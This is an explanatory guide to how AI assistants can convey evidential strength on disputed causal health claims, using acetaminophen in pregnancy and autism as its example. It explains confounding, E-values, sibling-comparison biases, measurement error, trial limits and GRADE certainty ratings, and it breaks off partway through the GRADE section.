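# How AI assistants should convey evidential strength on contested causal health claims

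## What an assistant has to convey about a disputed health claim

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot whether medicines, foods and habits cause or prevent illness. One such question is "Does taking Tylenol in pregnancy cause autism?" Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (also called paracetamol), a painkiller and fever reducer, and studies of its use in pregnancy disagree. The question contains a causal claim, which is a statement that changing an exposure (whether a pregnant woman takes the drug) would change an outcome (whether her child is autistic). An honest answer has to give the user a fair idea of how strong the evidence for that claim is.

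People who ask whether a disputed health claim is true may want to know different things. A woman in her first trimester with a fever probably wants to know whether to take a tablet tonight. The mother of an autistic six-year-old may want to know whether the tablets she took while pregnant are the reason her child is autistic. A student may only want to know whether the drug can ever have this effect, at any dose. *Studying asphyxiation in the lab*, a paper on experiments in forensic medicine, distinguishes potential causation, which is whether a factor can bring about an effect in some set of circumstances, from actual causation, which is whether it did so in a particular case. The student is asking about the first and the mother about the second. The answer to the student's question depends on background conditions and on the dose, and may be yes at one dose and no at another. Even a firm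 yes would not answer the mother's question, since her child might have been autistic anyway.

### Health questions put to assistants

Many people now ask AI assistants about health. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. The company's figure for January was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. For *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. They also found that 22% use them to learn about treatments and 18% to get information on matters they are uncomfortable talking about. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29%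 of US adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years before. Search engines are still more often the first choice for health guidance, with 24% of Americans turning first to one and 8% to an AI tool in YouGov's polling.

Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, classified more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. The largest category, at over 40%, was general information, and its most common topics were how particular treatments work and what causes diseases or raises the risk of them. They suspect that personal worries prompt many of these general questions. When people asked about symptoms or conditions, one conversation in seven was about someone else, such as a child or a parent. The Tylenol question fits both patterns, because it is phrased generally and, when a pregnant woman asks it, it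 is about her baby as well as herself.

A search engine answers a question about a disputed health claim with a ranked list of pages, which can show some of the disagreement, such as a hospital's reassurance next to a news story about a worrying study. An assistant writes a single answer in an even tone, tailored to what the person has told it, so the reader sees only the disagreement that the answer mentions. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, adds that nobody else sees the answer, so nobody challenges it. He has a stake in the argument because he founded Metafact to help people weigh health evidence, but research on how people search gives it some support. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), participants who had only chat made almost no attempt to verify what they read, while those who also had web search checked more often, sometimes using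 one system to test the other. The same study found no significant link between checking and reaching the right answer, so having search results doesn't guarantee that people will reach it either.

In a late-2025 Gallup survey, 14% of recent users of AI for health said the advice had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider in the previous 30 days.

Developers commonly attach a notice such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fuller warnings work better, in a preregistered experiment with 500 people. Some participants saw only a generic disclaimer, while others first read a series of cards on the risks of language models. The cards lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation, and by more when they dealt with health, but they did not make people more confident about when to rely on an assistant. Such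 a notice is also the same whether the question is about smoking and lung cancer or about Tylenol and autism, so readers can learn which answer rests on better evidence only from the answers themselves.

### Five quantities in one answer

"There is a small chance that Tylenol causes autism" has at least two readings. It could mean that the drug probably has no such effect, or that it certainly has one, in a small number of children. Everyday wording runs together five quantities that an answer needs to keep apart:

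- The probability that a causal effect exists, meaning how likely it is that taking the drug changes the chance of autism at all.
- The effect size, meaning how much the outcome changes with the exposure.
- The certainty of the evidence, meaning how far the whole body of studies justifies confidence that the true effect lies near the estimate, or on one side of some threshold. GRADE, the most widely used framework for rating it, has four levels, from high to very low.
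- The model's confidence in its own recall, meaning how likely it is that the assistant has the studies and their numbers right.
- Whether the person should act, which depends on all of the above and also on the alternatives, the cost of being wrong and what the person cares about.

Two invented cases show that strong evidence for a harm doesn't mean the harm is large, and that weak evidence doesn't mean it is small. Suppose trials with 200,000 participants show that an allergy tablet gives a mild rash to one extra person in every 1,000 who take it. Suppose also that the only study of a certain glue solvent followed 80 pregnant factory workers, and that 12 of the 40 who handled the solvent miscarried, compared with 6 of the 40 who did not handle it. The women who handled it also worked more night shifts.

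| | Allergy tablet and rash | Solvent and miscarriage |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a causal effect | Close to 100% | Unclear, perhaps one in three |
| Effect size | 1 extra rash per 1,000 people | 15 extra miscarriages per 100 pregnancies, if the estimate is right |
| Certainty of the evidence | High | Very low |
| Model's confidence in its recall | Low, if it is working from memory and may be mixing up 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 100 | High, if it has the paper open |
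| Sensible action | Keep taking the tablet if it helps | Ask for other duties until the birth |

The weak evidence here gives a pregnant worker good reason to change duties, because the change is a small burden and a miscarriage is a grave loss, while the strong evidence concerns an effect that hardly matters. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, a review of papers in a general medical journal, points out that anyone acting under uncertainty has to weigh the harm each kind of error would do in their situation. Regulators, for example, guard against approving useless drugs because that mistake is expensive. For the pregnant worker, the worse mistake is to ignore a real risk. But if no other job were available and she stood to lose her income, the same weak study might not justify giving up her current duties.

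Probability and certainty are the easiest pair to confuse. If the trials of the allergy tablet had found no extra rashes, the certainty of the evidence could be just as high, while the probability of a meaningful effect would be close to zero. High certainty can therefore support a firm conclusion that there is no meaningful effect. For the solvent, "one in three" is little more than a guess, and one good study could move it to 5% or 90%. An assistant that gives this figure should also say how thin the evidence is.

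How accurately an assistant recalls a figure is also separate from how strong the evidence is. An assistant with the solvent paper open can repeat "12 of 40" exactly, and a precise figure sounds authoritative, but quoting it exactly doesn't strengthen the evidence from a study of 80 workers.

### Association, causation and three kinds of study

Two things are associated when they occur together more often than chance would predict. An association may reflect causation, but it can also arise from confounding, in which a third factor influences both the exposure and the outcome. For example, pregnant women take acetaminophen for fever and infection, among other reasons. If fever itself affected the developing brain, children whose mothers took the drug would differ from other children even if the drug had no effect on brain development.

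Researchers can adjust for confounders statistically if they have measured them. *Familial confounding or measurement error?* gives the example of conscientious people, who tend to live longer. Conscientiousness may lengthen life, or the same genes may favour both conscientiousness and long life. If a study has no data on a confounder or measures it poorly, some of the distortion remains after adjustment, and the published estimate does not directly show how much.

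Three designs deal with this problem in different ways.

A cohort study follows exposed and unexposed people and compares their outcomes. It can follow very large numbers of people for many years, so it can detect rare or late outcomes. Because the researchers don't assign the exposure, the groups can differ in other ways, and the conclusions depend on how well the researchers measured and adjusted for those differences.

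A sibling comparison looks at brothers and sisters who differ in exposure. *Causal inference with observational data* describes a mother who smoked during one pregnancy but not another. Her children have the same parents and largely the same home, and comparing them removes half of the genetic confounding, whereas comparing identical twins would remove all of it. *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies* explains that the design controls for everything siblings share, including factors that nobody has measured or thought of. It does not control for what changed between the pregnancies. A mother is older the second time and may also be less likely to smoke. The design also excludes families with only one child, so the result may not apply to them.

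In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so any other differences between the groups are accidental and tend to shrink as the trial gets larger. This applies to unknown confounders as well as known ones, which is the main reason trials carry so much weight. Many questions are never tested in a trial, because researchers cannot ethically assign people to an exposure they think is harmful, or because tracking a rare childhood outcome would require a great many pregnancies and years of follow-up. There is no trial evidence on whether acetaminophen use in pregnancy causes autism.

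### Relative and absolute risk

Studies of all three kinds report effect sizes, and the same result can look alarming or trivial depending on how a writer states it. For example, an invented condition might affect 20 in every 1,000 children whose mothers did not take a certain medicine and 25 in every 1,000 whose mothers did. The relative risk is 1.25 (25 divided by 20), which would appear in a headline as "a 25% higher risk". The absolute difference is 5 in 1,000, or one additional case for every 200 exposed children. The condition is absent in 975 of every 1,000 exposed children, compared with 980 of every 1,000 unexposed children.

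If the condition instead affects 2 in 10,000 unexposed children, the same relative risk of 1.25 means 2.5 in 10,000 exposed children, or one additional case for every 20,000. "25% higher" describes both cases, so a reader who hears only the ratio cannot tell them apart or judge whether the difference is worth acting on.

Research papers often report an odds ratio instead. The odds in a group are the number of people with the condition divided by the number without it, and the odds ratio is the odds among the exposed divided by the odds among the unexposed. In the first example it is about 1.26, almost the same as the relative risk, but the difference grows as the outcome becomes more common. None of these figures shows whether the medicine causes the condition. The medicine produced the "one additional case for every 200" only if the association is causal. If confounding explains the association,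 those children would have had the condition without the medicine.

### Making the claim specific

Before anyone can put a number or a rating on a claim, they have to settle what it claims. Reviewers of medical evidence begin with a template called PICO (population, intervention, comparison, outcome). For harmful or suspect exposures, they replace the intervention with an exposure and call it PECO. *A primer on systematic reviews in toxicology* stresses that the exposure needs to be described in detail, including how the substance enters the body, how long the exposure lasts and the range of doses. PICOTS extends PICO with timing and setting, and *Tutorials in population neuroimaging* recommends it as a starting point for choosing a study design.

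For example, reviewers used *The Navigation Guide*, a review method for environmental health, to study the industrial chemical PFOA. They asked whether "developmental exposure to PFOA or its salts" affects fetal growth in humans, and specified exposure before or during pregnancy, or directly to the fetus. They wrote a separate specification for the animal studies so that a finding in animals would not be mistaken for a finding about people.

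The Tylenol question needs the same treatment. One possible version looks like this:

| Element | In the question as asked | In a version that studies could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Unstated | Women with a single pregnancy, and their children |
| Exposure | "Taking Tylenol" | Acetaminophen by mouth, under any brand name |
| Dose | Unstated | Standard doses on more than seven days in total |
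| Timing | "In pregnancy" | Second or third trimester |
| Comparison | Unstated | Women with the same illness who took no painkiller |
| Outcome | "Autism" | A clinical diagnosis of autism by age ten |

Every row allows other choices, and the evidence may differ between them. People most often leave out the comparison. A woman with a high fever is choosing between acetaminophen, another drug and leaving the fever untreated. A study that compares acetaminophen users with healthy women who needed no treatment does not address that choice.

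Epidemiologists disagree about how far to take this. Hernán and Taubman hold that a causal claim has a clear meaning only when it refers to a specific intervention. People can lose weight through exercise or liposuction, with different effects on their survival, so "obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year" is ill defined unless it specifies how people would lose the weight. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* sets out this argument and objects that it would rule out obesity, high blood pressure and inherited gene variants as causes, although epidemiologists have long studied them successfully as such. Hernán and Taubman's standard is more useful for someone asking an assistant what to do, because that person has an action in mind. A question about taking a tablet meets the standard fairly easily, but "does stress cause miscarriage?" does not, so an assistant would have to ask what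 kind of stress the person means and what they could change.

Users seldom supply these details, and the omission affects the answers they get. *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* reports two studies of questions about medical screening. In the first, the quality of the models' answers depended on how well informed the prompt was. In the second, 300 laypeople put questions to one of three models and often got poor answers. Brief advice on prompting improved the results, but they stayed below the standard for evidence-based health communication. The researchers registered the work in October 2024, and current models are much stronger. But even a stronger model cannot know how many tablets a user has taken unless the user says so, so it can either ask or state which version of the question it has answered.

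## Why studies of the same question disagree

Two studies of the same question can reach different answers because of chance or bias. Chance matters less as studies get larger, but bias pushes a result in one direction however many people take part. *Reliable Panel Regression* (Rosenberg, 2026) shows that in comparisons of countries over time, a larger sample can even make matters worse, because the confidence interval (the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data) narrows around the wrong value. Cohort studies, sibling comparisons and randomized trials are open to different biases, and it is often possible to work out the likely direction of each bias.

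### How cohort studies go wrong

The reason people take a medicine may itself affect the outcome, a problem epidemiologists call confounding by indication. Ahlqvist, Lee and Chiu (2026), in *Sibling Comparisons to Account for Confounding in Observational Studies*, give the example of an aggressive treatment that doctors tend to choose for patients with a poor prognosis. A simple comparison underestimates its benefit because the treated patients were sicker to begin with. Fever, the possible confounder described earlier, would make acetaminophen look worse in the same way. The bias is in the opposite direction when doctors avoid giving a drug to frail patients, because those who receive it are healthier than average.

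Inherited genes are another source of confounding. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, a review, describes a study that scored mothers on the gene variants linked to ADHD. In that study, each standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with 11% higher odds of taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) late in pregnancy. Children inherit many of those variants, so users' children would have slightly higher rates of ADHD even if the drug had no effect. The association is weak, but such scores capture only part of the genetic risk, so the confounding could be larger than the score suggests.

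Confounding by lifestyle can hide a harm as well as exaggerate one. *Low to Moderate Prenatal Alcohol Exposure and Neurodevelopmental Outcomes* (Bandoli, Hayes and Delker, 2023) reviewed 36 studies of light or moderate drinking in pregnancy. Most found no association with the child's development, and a few found better cognitive scores among exposed children. One Australian study it discusses found that heavy drinkers were more likely than light drinkers to have a low income, be single, or report depression or anxiety. If light drinkers are also better off than women who don't drink at all, their children may do well for reasons unrelated to alcohol, which could mask a small harm.

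The results of cohort studies also depend on how well they record the exposure. Many studies of alcohol assign a single drinking category to a whole pregnancy, although women often stop drinking once they know they are pregnant. Errors of this kind usually shrink an association. The effect of recall errors is less predictable. Bandoli and colleagues note that a mother who sees problems in her child may underreport her drinking because of stigma, which in extreme cases could make alcohol look protective. But women also tend to report more drinking when asked after the birth than during pregnancy, so the later reports may sometimes be more accurate.

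Family size can produce an association too. *Prenatal Vitamins and the Risk of Offspring Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Friel, Leyland and colleagues, 2021) points out that women take supplements more often in their first pregnancy, and that families with an autistic child go on to have fewer children. First-born children are therefore overrepresented both among children exposed to supplements and among autistic children. In one study it reviews, an apparent increase in risk disappeared when the researchers looked only at first-born boys.

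### The E-value

*Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Reassurance Amidst Uncertainty* lists infection, psychiatric illness, smoking and body mass index among the confounders that studies of acetaminophen often fail to measure. Researchers can still calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain their result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017) proposed a simple measure of this, the E-value, in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*.

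Two numbers describe the strength of an unmeasured confounder. One, RR_UD, is how many times higher the risk of the outcome is in people who have the confounder. The other, RR_EU, is how many times more common the confounder is among exposed people than among unexposed people. The largest factor by which it could inflate the observed risk ratio is

B = (RR_UD × RR_EU) / (RR_UD + RR_EU − 1)

To get the E-value, set both numbers equal to E and find the E at which B is as large as the observed risk ratio. That means solving E² / (2E − 1) = RR, which gives

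E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 1.18, the part under the root is 1.18 × 0.18, or about 0.212. Its square root is about 0.46, so the E-value is about 1.64. A confounder that raised the risk of the outcome 1.64-fold, and was 1.64 times as common among the exposed, could account for the whole association. A weaker one could not. (For a risk ratio below 1, the calculation starts from its inverse.)

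The lower end of the confidence interval needs its own E-value. If the interval around 1.18 ran from 1.05 to 1.33, the E-value for 1.05 would be about 1.28, so quite weak confounding could make the result compatible with no effect. When the interval includes 1, the E-value for the lower end is 1.

VanderWeele and Ding apply the E-value to studies of breastfeeding. In one, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as babies fed only breast milk, after adjustment for income and several other factors but not for smoking. The E-value is about 7.2, or 3.0 for the lower confidence limit, so smoking would have to be a very strong confounder to explain the association. For childhood leukaemia, the risk ratio was 0.80 in favour of breastfeeding, with a p-value below 0.001, but the E-value is only 1.8. The association with ovarian cancer had a larger p-value,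 0.006, but a higher E-value, 3.4. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation of an association but has no bearing on whether confounding explains it.

An E-value of 1.64 does not give the probability that a suitable confounder exists, and the confounder's associations with the exposure and the outcome need not be equally strong. A confounder that tripled the risk of the outcome could explain a risk ratio of 1.18 while being only 1.3 times as common among exposed people as among unexposed people, but it would have to be very common in both groups. If 13% of exposed and 10% of unexposed people had it, it would produce a risk ratio of only about 1.05.

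The meaning of an E-value also depends on what the study has already adjusted for, since it refers to confounding beyond the measured factors. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) sets no cut-off for a large E-value. It recommends comparing the E-value with the known strength of specific confounders, and warns that several unmeasured confounders acting together can defeat even a large one. Researchers often skip these steps. In an audit the paper discusses, only 34 of 87 articles with E-values named a possible unmeasured confounder, and 33 gave the E-value for the estimate alone. The E-value also does not cover faulty exposure records, missing data or the way people entered the study. A low E-value weakens the case for causation, but it is not evidence that the exposure is safe.

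### Which siblings count

A sibling comparison avoids much of this by design, but it uses far less of the data. Suppose a register holds 100,000 pairs of siblings, and in 5,000 of them the mother took a certain drug in just one of the two pregnancies. A simple analysis drops the other 95,000 pairs because their siblings don't differ in exposure. Suppose also that exactly one child is autistic in 150 of the 5,000 pairs. Only these "doubly discordant" pairs, which differ in both exposure and outcome, contribute to the standard estimate. If the autistic child is the exposed one in 80 pairs and the unexposed one in 70, the odds ratio is 80/70, or 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.83 to 1.58. That interval includes both a modest reduction in the odds of autism and a 50% increase.

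*Sibling-Comparison Designs, Are They Worth the Effort?*, a commentary, discusses a Californian study of smoking in pregnancy and autism. The study's sibling estimate was too imprecise to confirm or refute the result from the full cohort, but the commentary still describes the sibling analysis as worth including.

The families that remain may also be unusual. In *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies*, Sjölander, Öberg and Frisell show that sibling comparisons give more weight to families whose children differ more in exposure. This weighting is harmless if the drug has the same effect in every family. If the effect depends on something the siblings share, such as their parents' genes, the estimate can be misleading. In one of their constructed examples, the average effect across all families is exactly zero, but the sibling estimate converges to 0.4.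 Measuring exposure on a continuous scale does not remove the problem. Sjölander and colleagues recommend a different statistical model that estimates the average effect across the population.

A mother who took a drug in one pregnancy and not in the other usually had a reason, and that reason is a potential confounder that the siblings do not share. *Sibling comparison designs* (Frisell, Öberg and colleagues, 2012) used algebra and simulations to show that such confounders bias a sibling estimate more severely than an estimate that does not compare siblings. When siblings resemble each other less in the confounder than in the exposure, the sibling estimate is always more biased. For acetaminophen, a high fever in only one pregnancy would be such a confounder, and it could make the drug look more harmful in a sibling comparison.

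The same problem can lower an estimate. *Association of caesarean delivery with offspring health outcomes* combined a meta-analysis with a simulation and concluded that sibling comparisons may underestimate the associations, because they adjust poorly for differences between pregnancies, such as the mother's age. It recommends using large cohort studies to research delivery instead. That advice makes sense where differences between pregnancies matter more than differences between families, but it could lead researchers to the worse estimate for an exposure with strong genetic confounding.

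Comparing siblings can remove part of a real effect when they share a mediator, which is a step on the path from exposure to outcome. Suppose drinking in one pregnancy contributes to a divorce, and the divorce affects the behaviour of both children. The comparison misses this part of the harm to the exposed child because the unexposed sibling lived through the same divorce. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Uncertain Evidence, Certain Consequences* raises the possibility of a biological version, in which oxidative stress or hormonal disruption is partly shared within families. This could hide much of an effect only if exposure in one pregnancy changed something that also affected the other child.

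### When one pregnancy affects the next

The most striking failure of sibling comparisons comes from a study of fertility treatment. In *The challenges of selective fertility and carryover effects in within-sibship analyses*, Westvik-Johari, Håberg and colleagues (2023) used data on 5.7 million single births in four Nordic countries to compare babies conceived through assisted reproduction (fertilization outside the body) with babies conceived naturally. The odds of stillbirth or death in the first four weeks were 21% higher after assisted reproduction in the whole population, but 64% lower among siblings conceived in different ways. Assisted reproduction also appears to raise the risk of preterm birth, so it is hard to believe that it saves lives on that scale.

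Parents' decisions after a loss explain the reversal. Women whose first baby died were more likely to have another pregnancy, which is selective fertility. They were also more likely to use assisted reproduction for it. This is a carryover effect, in which the exposure or outcome of one pregnancy influences the next. The comparison therefore included many pairs in which a naturally conceived baby had died and a later baby, conceived with treatment, had survived. Among naturally conceived babies, 1.29% died in the discordant families, compared with 0.52% in the whole population. Among babies conceived with assisted reproduction, the rates were nearly the same, at 0.72% and 0.68%.

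The researchers detected the problem by looking at birth order. The apparent protection came mainly from families in which the natural conception came first. They then compared second pregnancies only among women whose first pregnancies had the same conception method and outcome. The association was no longer consistent in either direction, and they concluded that it remains unclear whether assisted reproduction contributes to these deaths.

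Carryover could exaggerate harm in studies of medicines. If a mother took a painkiller, had an autistic child and then avoided the painkiller in her next pregnancy, her family would add a pair in which the exposed child is autistic. Public warnings about a drug make such decisions more likely. In *Maternal prescribed opioid analgesic use during pregnancy*, the researchers checked for carryover by comparing first-born cousins, who have no older siblings to influence the pregnancy. They also repeated the main analysis among women with more than one birth, to see whether these women differed from the rest.

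### Why measurement error matters more between siblings

Siblings usually have similar exposures, because a woman who often takes painkillers in one pregnancy tends to do so in the next. A sibling comparison uses only the differences in exposure between siblings, and part of each difference is recording error. Because the real differences are usually small, error makes up a larger share of them than it does of the differences between unrelated children.

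We can derive the size of the problem by treating each child's measured exposure as the true exposure plus random error, and assuming that the errors are unrelated to the true exposures and to each other. If V is the variance of measured exposure across children, and reliability, λ, is the share of V that reflects true differences, then the variance of true exposure is λV. If ρ is the correlation between siblings' measured exposures, the covariance of those measurements is ρV, which comes entirely from the true exposures because the errors are unrelated.

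The variance of a difference between two quantities is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. This gives:

- Variance of the measured difference between siblings: 2V − 2ρV = 2V(1 − ρ)
- Variance of the true difference between siblings: 2λV − 2ρV = 2V(λ − ρ)

The reliability of the within-pair difference is the second divided by the first:

(λ − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

With λ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, a sibling comparison recovers 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, of the true effect. If the true effect of a given dose of a drug is 10 points on a symptom scale, an otherwise perfect cohort study will find 8 points and an otherwise perfect sibling comparison will find 6. The table gives the share recovered by a sibling comparison for other values of λ and ρ.

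| Reliability of the exposure measure | Sibling correlation 0.3 | Sibling correlation 0.5 | Sibling correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 80% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 60% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 57% | 40% | 0% |

In the bottom right corner, the siblings' true exposures are identical, so every measured difference is an error. Rosenberg applies the same formula to countries, where a measure of democracy may be accurate overall but track year-to-year changes poorly.

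In *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues simulated the consequences of measurement error. They created families in which the exposure truly caused the outcome and there was no confounding. They then ran a common test for familial confounding, which checks whether the family's average exposure predicts the outcome over and above the child's own exposure. With a reliability of 0.7, a sibling correlation of 0.4 and 2,000 pairs, about 90% of the samples wrongly indicated familial confounding at the conventional threshold of P < 0.05, and about 30% did at P < 0.001. Larger samples raise this risk because they detect the spurious family effect more easily. Identical twins often have such similar exposures that even a reliability of 0.9 may not be enough.

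*Breakdown Reliability for Saturated Fixed-Effect Inference* (Halkiewicz, 2026) stresses that formulas of this kind apply to random error in a continuous exposure and fail for a misrecorded yes-or-no exposure. In that case the error depends on the truth, because a record can only miss a woman who took the drug or wrongly list one who did not. Misrecording can still weaken a sibling comparison more than a cohort study, though the arithmetic is different. Suppose half of all pregnant women take a drug, records miss half of the users at random, and three in four siblings of an exposed child are also exposed. In a cohort study, a third of the children recorded as unexposed would in fact be exposed. Among sibling pairs whose records differ, the child recorded as unexposed would in fact be exposed in 60%. The cohort study would therefore recover two thirds of the true difference in risk, and the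 sibling comparison 40%.

A sibling comparison that finds no effect can therefore mean that family background produced the cohort result, or that the study measured the exposure too poorly to detect a real effect. This ambiguity affects the Swedish and Hong Kong sibling studies of acetaminophen, which a later section examines. Some null results are still informative. In the example with λ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, error alone would reduce the cohort's 8 points to 6, so a precise sibling estimate near zero would need some other explanation. Random error of this kind also cannot create an effect where none exists, because it only shrinks effects toward zero.

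Better measurements can sometimes show whether an association is weaker between siblings because of familial confounding or poor measurement. *Maternal body mass index in early pregnancy and autism in offspring* found weaker associations between siblings than in the full cohorts in both Sweden and Denmark. Swedish clinics weigh women at the first antenatal visit, while Danish women report their own weight. If poor measurement had caused the weakening, it should have been milder in Sweden, but the two countries showed a similar pattern. Familial confounding is therefore the more likely explanation in this case.

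### What randomized trials can miss

Random assignment deals with confounding, but it does not guarantee that people take the treatment. Trials normally compare everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not they took it. This intention-to-treat analysis keeps the groups comparable but dilutes the effect. Suppose a drug causes 10 extra cases of nausea per 1,000 people who take it. If 40% of the treatment group never take it and 10% of the control group obtain it elsewhere, the groups differ in use by only 50 percentage points, and the trial will find about 5 extra cases per 1,000. Dilution is greater still when a trial assigns only encouragement to use a treatment, as the large breastfeeding trial in a later section did. *Clinical effects of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonist in type 2 diabetes*, which used patient records to imitate a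 trial, lists stopping treatment as one reason its estimates may be too small. Dilution makes estimates of a benefit conservative, but it also makes a treatment with a suspected harm look safer than it is.

Short follow-up and small samples also limit trials. A trial in pregnancy that ends at birth cannot detect an effect on autism, which doctors diagnose years later. Friel and colleagues put the prevalence of autism at about 1.5%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 35,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a risk ratio of 1.18 from that baseline, before allowing for dropouts. A smaller trial that found no difference would be weak evidence of safety.

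A trial may also have tested something different from what the user is asking about. Results from three days of treatment do not establish what happens after two months of daily use. An older person with kidney disease may respond differently from a trial's healthy volunteers in their twenties. These differences do not predictably make the treatment better or worse for the user. A higher dose may do more harm, but a sicker patient may benefit more.

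### Triangulation and controls

Every study design can be biased, so researchers can look for agreement between designs that are biased in different ways, an approach called triangulation. If confounding probably inflates a cohort estimate and measurement error probably shrinks a sibling estimate, a harm that appears in both is harder to dismiss. The two estimates can also give a range for the true effect. Suppose the cohort estimate is 8 points, the sibling estimate is 3, and the within-pair reliability is 0.6. Correcting the sibling estimate for measurement error gives 3/0.6, or 5. By this reasoning, which Rosenberg uses, the true effect lies between 5 and 8. The reasoning works only if the cohort estimate is too high on balance and the sibling estimate has no other serious bias.

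Agreement between two studies adds little evidence when they share a weakness. For example, a cohort study and a sibling comparison that use the same incomplete prescription records may both miss an effect. *Prescribed opioid analgesic use in pregnancy and risk of neurodevelopmental disorders* interprets agreement more carefully. It adjusted for measured factors, compared women with painful conditions and compared siblings, and it names a weakness of each approach. The researchers were more confident because the designs agreed, but they acknowledged that they could not rule out small effects and that the prescription records used in all three comparisons do not show whether women took the tablets.

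Researchers often have too few suitable studies to triangulate. Friel and colleagues tried to do so for prenatal multivitamins and autism and found 12 eligible studies, of which only one compared siblings, two used negative controls and one examined genes. The apparent protection was weaker in the sibling analysis. The genetic study found an association with folate only where the mother or child had a gene variant that makes the body process folate less efficiently. Income or healthy habits would be unlikely to produce that pattern, but nobody had yet repeated the finding in a larger sample.

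A negative control is a comparison in which the suspected cause cannot plausibly have an effect but the suspected bias can. To test whether a drug taken in pregnancy causes autism, researchers might look at the father's use of it. His tablets do not reach the fetus, so if his use predicts autism as strongly as the mother's does, shared family factors are a likely reason. The mother's use after the birth can serve the same purpose. The control can also be an outcome that the suspected cause should not affect. If older people who had a flu vaccine die less often even in summer, when there is little flu, they were probably healthier to begin with. A negative control helps only if it is subject to the same bias as the main comparison. A study with poor records of fathers' medicines may find no association with the father's use even when confounding by family factors is strong.

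A positive control is an effect already known to be real, which researchers look for to test whether a study can detect such effects. For example, folic acid around conception can prevent up to 70% of neural tube defects (malformations of the brain and spine). A study of supplements and autism could check whether women recorded as taking folic acid had fewer babies with these defects. If it finds no reduction, its records are probably too poor, or its sample too small, for a null result on autism to mean much.

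### Checks for conflicting results

1. Compare the questions. Write down the population, dose, timing, comparison and outcome for each study. One study of any use and another of a month's daily use may both be right.
2. See whether the results conflict at all. The invented cohort estimate of 1.18 (1.05 to 1.33) and sibling estimate of 1.14 (0.83 to 1.58) are close together, although only the first is statistically significant.
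3. Find out how each study recorded the exposure. If a sibling comparison found less than the cohort study, estimate how much of the gap measurement error could produce.
4. For a cohort study, name the most likely unmeasured confounder and its direction, then compare its known strength with the E-value for the confidence limit.
5. For a sibling comparison, look for the number of doubly discordant pairs, the reason the exposure changed between pregnancies, and separate results by birth order.
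6. For a trial, check how many people in each group took the treatment, and whether follow-up lasted long enough for the outcome to appear.
7. Look for negative and positive controls, and check that they are open to the same errors as the main result.
8. Set the likely direction of each bias beside the direction of the disagreement. If familial confounding and poor measurement would both explain the gap, and no further evidence separates them, give both explanations and leave the question open.

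## Rating the certainty of a body of evidence

Two careful people can do the same checks and still reach different degrees of confidence. A rating framework gives them common steps, so anyone who disagrees with the result can find the step they disagree with.

GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it, according to *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter in the handbook for reviewers at Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews. Guidance on GRADE has accumulated over two decades, and some of it is out of date. In 2025 a group of GRADE methodologists published a pared-down version, Core GRADE, in seven papers in the medical journal *BMJ*. Core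 GRADE is the clearest current account of the method, so the steps below follow it except where noted, although the GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed it.

### One rating for each outcome

Raters grade the evidence for each outcome separately, so one treatment can have several grades. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of compression stockings on long flights. Trials provide high-certainty evidence that the stockings prevent symptomless clots in the deep veins, moderate-certainty evidence on clots in the superficial veins and low-certainty evidence on swelling. The swelling scale had not been validated, and the people scoring it knew who had worn stockings. Saying "there is good evidence that flight stockings work" is therefore fair if it refers to symptomless deep-vein clots, but it overstates the evidence on swelling.

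Raters also have to decide what their certainty refers to. GRADE once defined certainty as confidence that an estimate is correct. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) replaced this with certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. For example, if a patient would take a blood thinner to lower their stroke risk by at least two percentage points, their decision would be the same whether the true drop was 2.1 points or 3.

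*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out two thresholds for rating certainty. One is no effect, and the other is the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. In the trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia that it uses as an example, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52. The interval excludes zero, so raters don't lower their certainty that the drugs save lives. If they count only a reduction of 10 or more deaths as important, the interval crosses the threshold and they rate down. If they set the threshold at 5, they don't. To interpret a rating such as "moderate certainty", readers therefore need to know which claim it applies to.

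### Five reasons to rate down

Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty, while evidence from observational studies starts at low because some confounding may remain after adjustment. Raters then subtract one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one, to a minimum of very low.

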